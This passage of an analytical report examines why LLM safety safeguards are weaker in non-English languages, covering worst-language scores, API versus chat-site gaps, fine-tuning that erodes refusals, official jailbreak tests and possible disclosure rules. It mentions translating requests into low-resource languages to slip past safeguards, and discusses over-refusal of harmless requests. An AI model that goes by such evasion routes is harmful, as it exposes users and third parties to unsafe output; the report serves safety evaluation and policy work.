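Sparse reporting was also common in 2025. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models with system reports. Twenty supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described both safety training and red teaming in several languages. Companies may test more than they report, so sparse reporting does not prove that testing is sparse too.

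Yong and colleagues want developers to report the result for the worst language as well as the average. They illustrate this with harmlessness scores from an earlier study of ten languages. ChatGPT averaged 85.6 out of 100 and Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, but in Bengali ChatGPT scored 62.6 and PaLM-2 scored 78.1. A buyer who looked only at the averages would choose ChatGPT and miss its lower score in Bengali. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69.3 and scored 18.4 in Bengali.

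A search company that rents a model can't assume its own product will match the developer's figures. The system prompt on Anthropic's chat site accounts for much of the site's good score, and API customers have to write their own. The difference between the API and the chat site is larger in long conversations. Fable 5.1 handled 60% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately through the API, compared with 94% on the chat site. Anthropic therefore encourages API customers to add safety instructions.

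Perplexity offers models from several developers, so it would have to test its product in each language with each model. The most informative figures on its refusals come from outsiders such as CCDH, which did not compare languages in its audit. Microsoft's accounts of Copilot include no failure rates.

### Money, and who gets hurt

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) argues in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that developers' incentives mainly favour better performance over security, and that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources. The first claim is the agency's judgement, as it gives no figures to support it.

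Companies may leave the weakness in place partly because they fear refusing too much. Users whose ordinary questions keep being refused may switch to a competitor, and stricter safeguards in a language the model handles badly could cause many such refusals. Anthropic measures over-refusal in the same seven languages, and OpenAI presents fewer unnecessary refusals as one of GPT-6 Astra's improvements. Neither company says how many customers it loses to refusals, so the commercial effect is conjecture.

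Anthropic's figures suggest that a model can give fewer unsafe responses without refusing many more harmless requests. Fable 5.1's unsafe rate was 4.86 percentage points lower on Anthropic's chat site than through the API, while its over-refusal rate was only 0.34 points higher. The trade-off could be much worse in low-resource languages, where training on translated refusals left Llama 3 nearly useless.

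Search companies also have a strong reason to use small models, because the model has to read several web pages for every answer. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At these prices, a 500-token answer based on 10,000 tokens of web pages would cost ten cents, and 10 million such answers would cost $1 million. A company running its own model pays less, but it still saves money by choosing a smaller one.

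The McGill audit found that the ChatGPT app mostly used a small model. Some small models still have large documented gaps between languages. Using a small model may therefore make a particular search product less safe in Swahili, but this is conjecture because audits of live products haven't tested it.

Modifying a model can also weaken its refusals. In an experiment described in the August 2026 review, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) found that training a safe model on a new language could make it less safe, even when the training text was harmless. A company that adapts an open model for Hausa speakers might therefore improve the model's Hausa while damaging its safeguards. Experiments have documented the effect, but how often it happens in products is unknown.

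The people harmed may have little influence over the company. The reviewers cite Inuwa-Dutse (2025), who tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in Hausa and found that it presented toxic local products as safe for humans. Hausa speakers who trusted that advice would be harmed, and a developer in the United States might never hear about it, particularly if few of its customers or staff speak Hausa. Such failures are plausibly fixed more slowly than failures in English, but none of these studies measures how long companies take.

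Companies still have a selfish reason to fix the most dangerous failures, because an English speaker can use translation software to send a request in Hausa, and the victim could be anywhere.

### Does the remaining gap matter?

A company could reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent. If a dangerous fact is already on thousands of web pages, refusing to repeat it in Zulu gives very little protection. Anthropic makes a similar argument about some detailed answers in its child-safety tests, saying they wouldn't meaningfully help an offender because literature on protecting children already contains the same information.

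Attackers also gain little from translating a request that already works in English, as the South African testers' requests often did. Improving the English safeguards could therefore prevent more harm than closing the remaining gap between languages.

Developers already prioritize the most serious harms. OpenAI describes its recent safeguard work largely in terms of cyberattacks. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless requests while it works on making the classifiers more accurate. This also shows that a company will accept over-refusal when it considers the danger serious enough.

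These are good arguments about attackers but much weaker ones about ordinary users. The Hausa speaker needed an accurate answer about a household product and wasn't looking for forbidden information. Someone who asks about self-harm in Albanian may be at risk even if every fact in the answer is public. Public information can also become more dangerous when a product quickly turns it into a workable plan, as in GAO's tests.

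A company that gives priority to the gravest harms still has to test in more than English if it wants its weapons safeguards to work in every language. It could first test a narrow set of catastrophic requests, then advice on health and self-harm in the languages its customers use most. This would take far less work than testing every kind of harm in every language.

### Official tests and legal duties

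In the joint government test, both models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Across languages, human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. They accepted a response only if it was both relevant and safe, so these figures don't show how many responses were unsafe.

Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. Privacy was an exception, since both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% and 14%.

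The two models' results on the same Swahili prompts differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. A gap that large suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal.

Vij and colleagues call these results indicative because they come from one run per language, with few graders. They mainly aimed to improve testing methods, and they don't reveal which model produced which results. Customers therefore can't use the test to choose between Mistral and Google, and neither company faces much pressure to respond.

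Anthropic's compliance framework covers binding rules under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules deal with severe risks from advanced models, but they don't list the languages in which a developer must test refusals. There are no before-and-after results yet to show how much a duty to test in specific languages would improve safeguards.

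A modest rule could require each company to publish its rates of unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests for every language it officially supports. Anthropic could publish both rates for seven languages from the tests it already runs.
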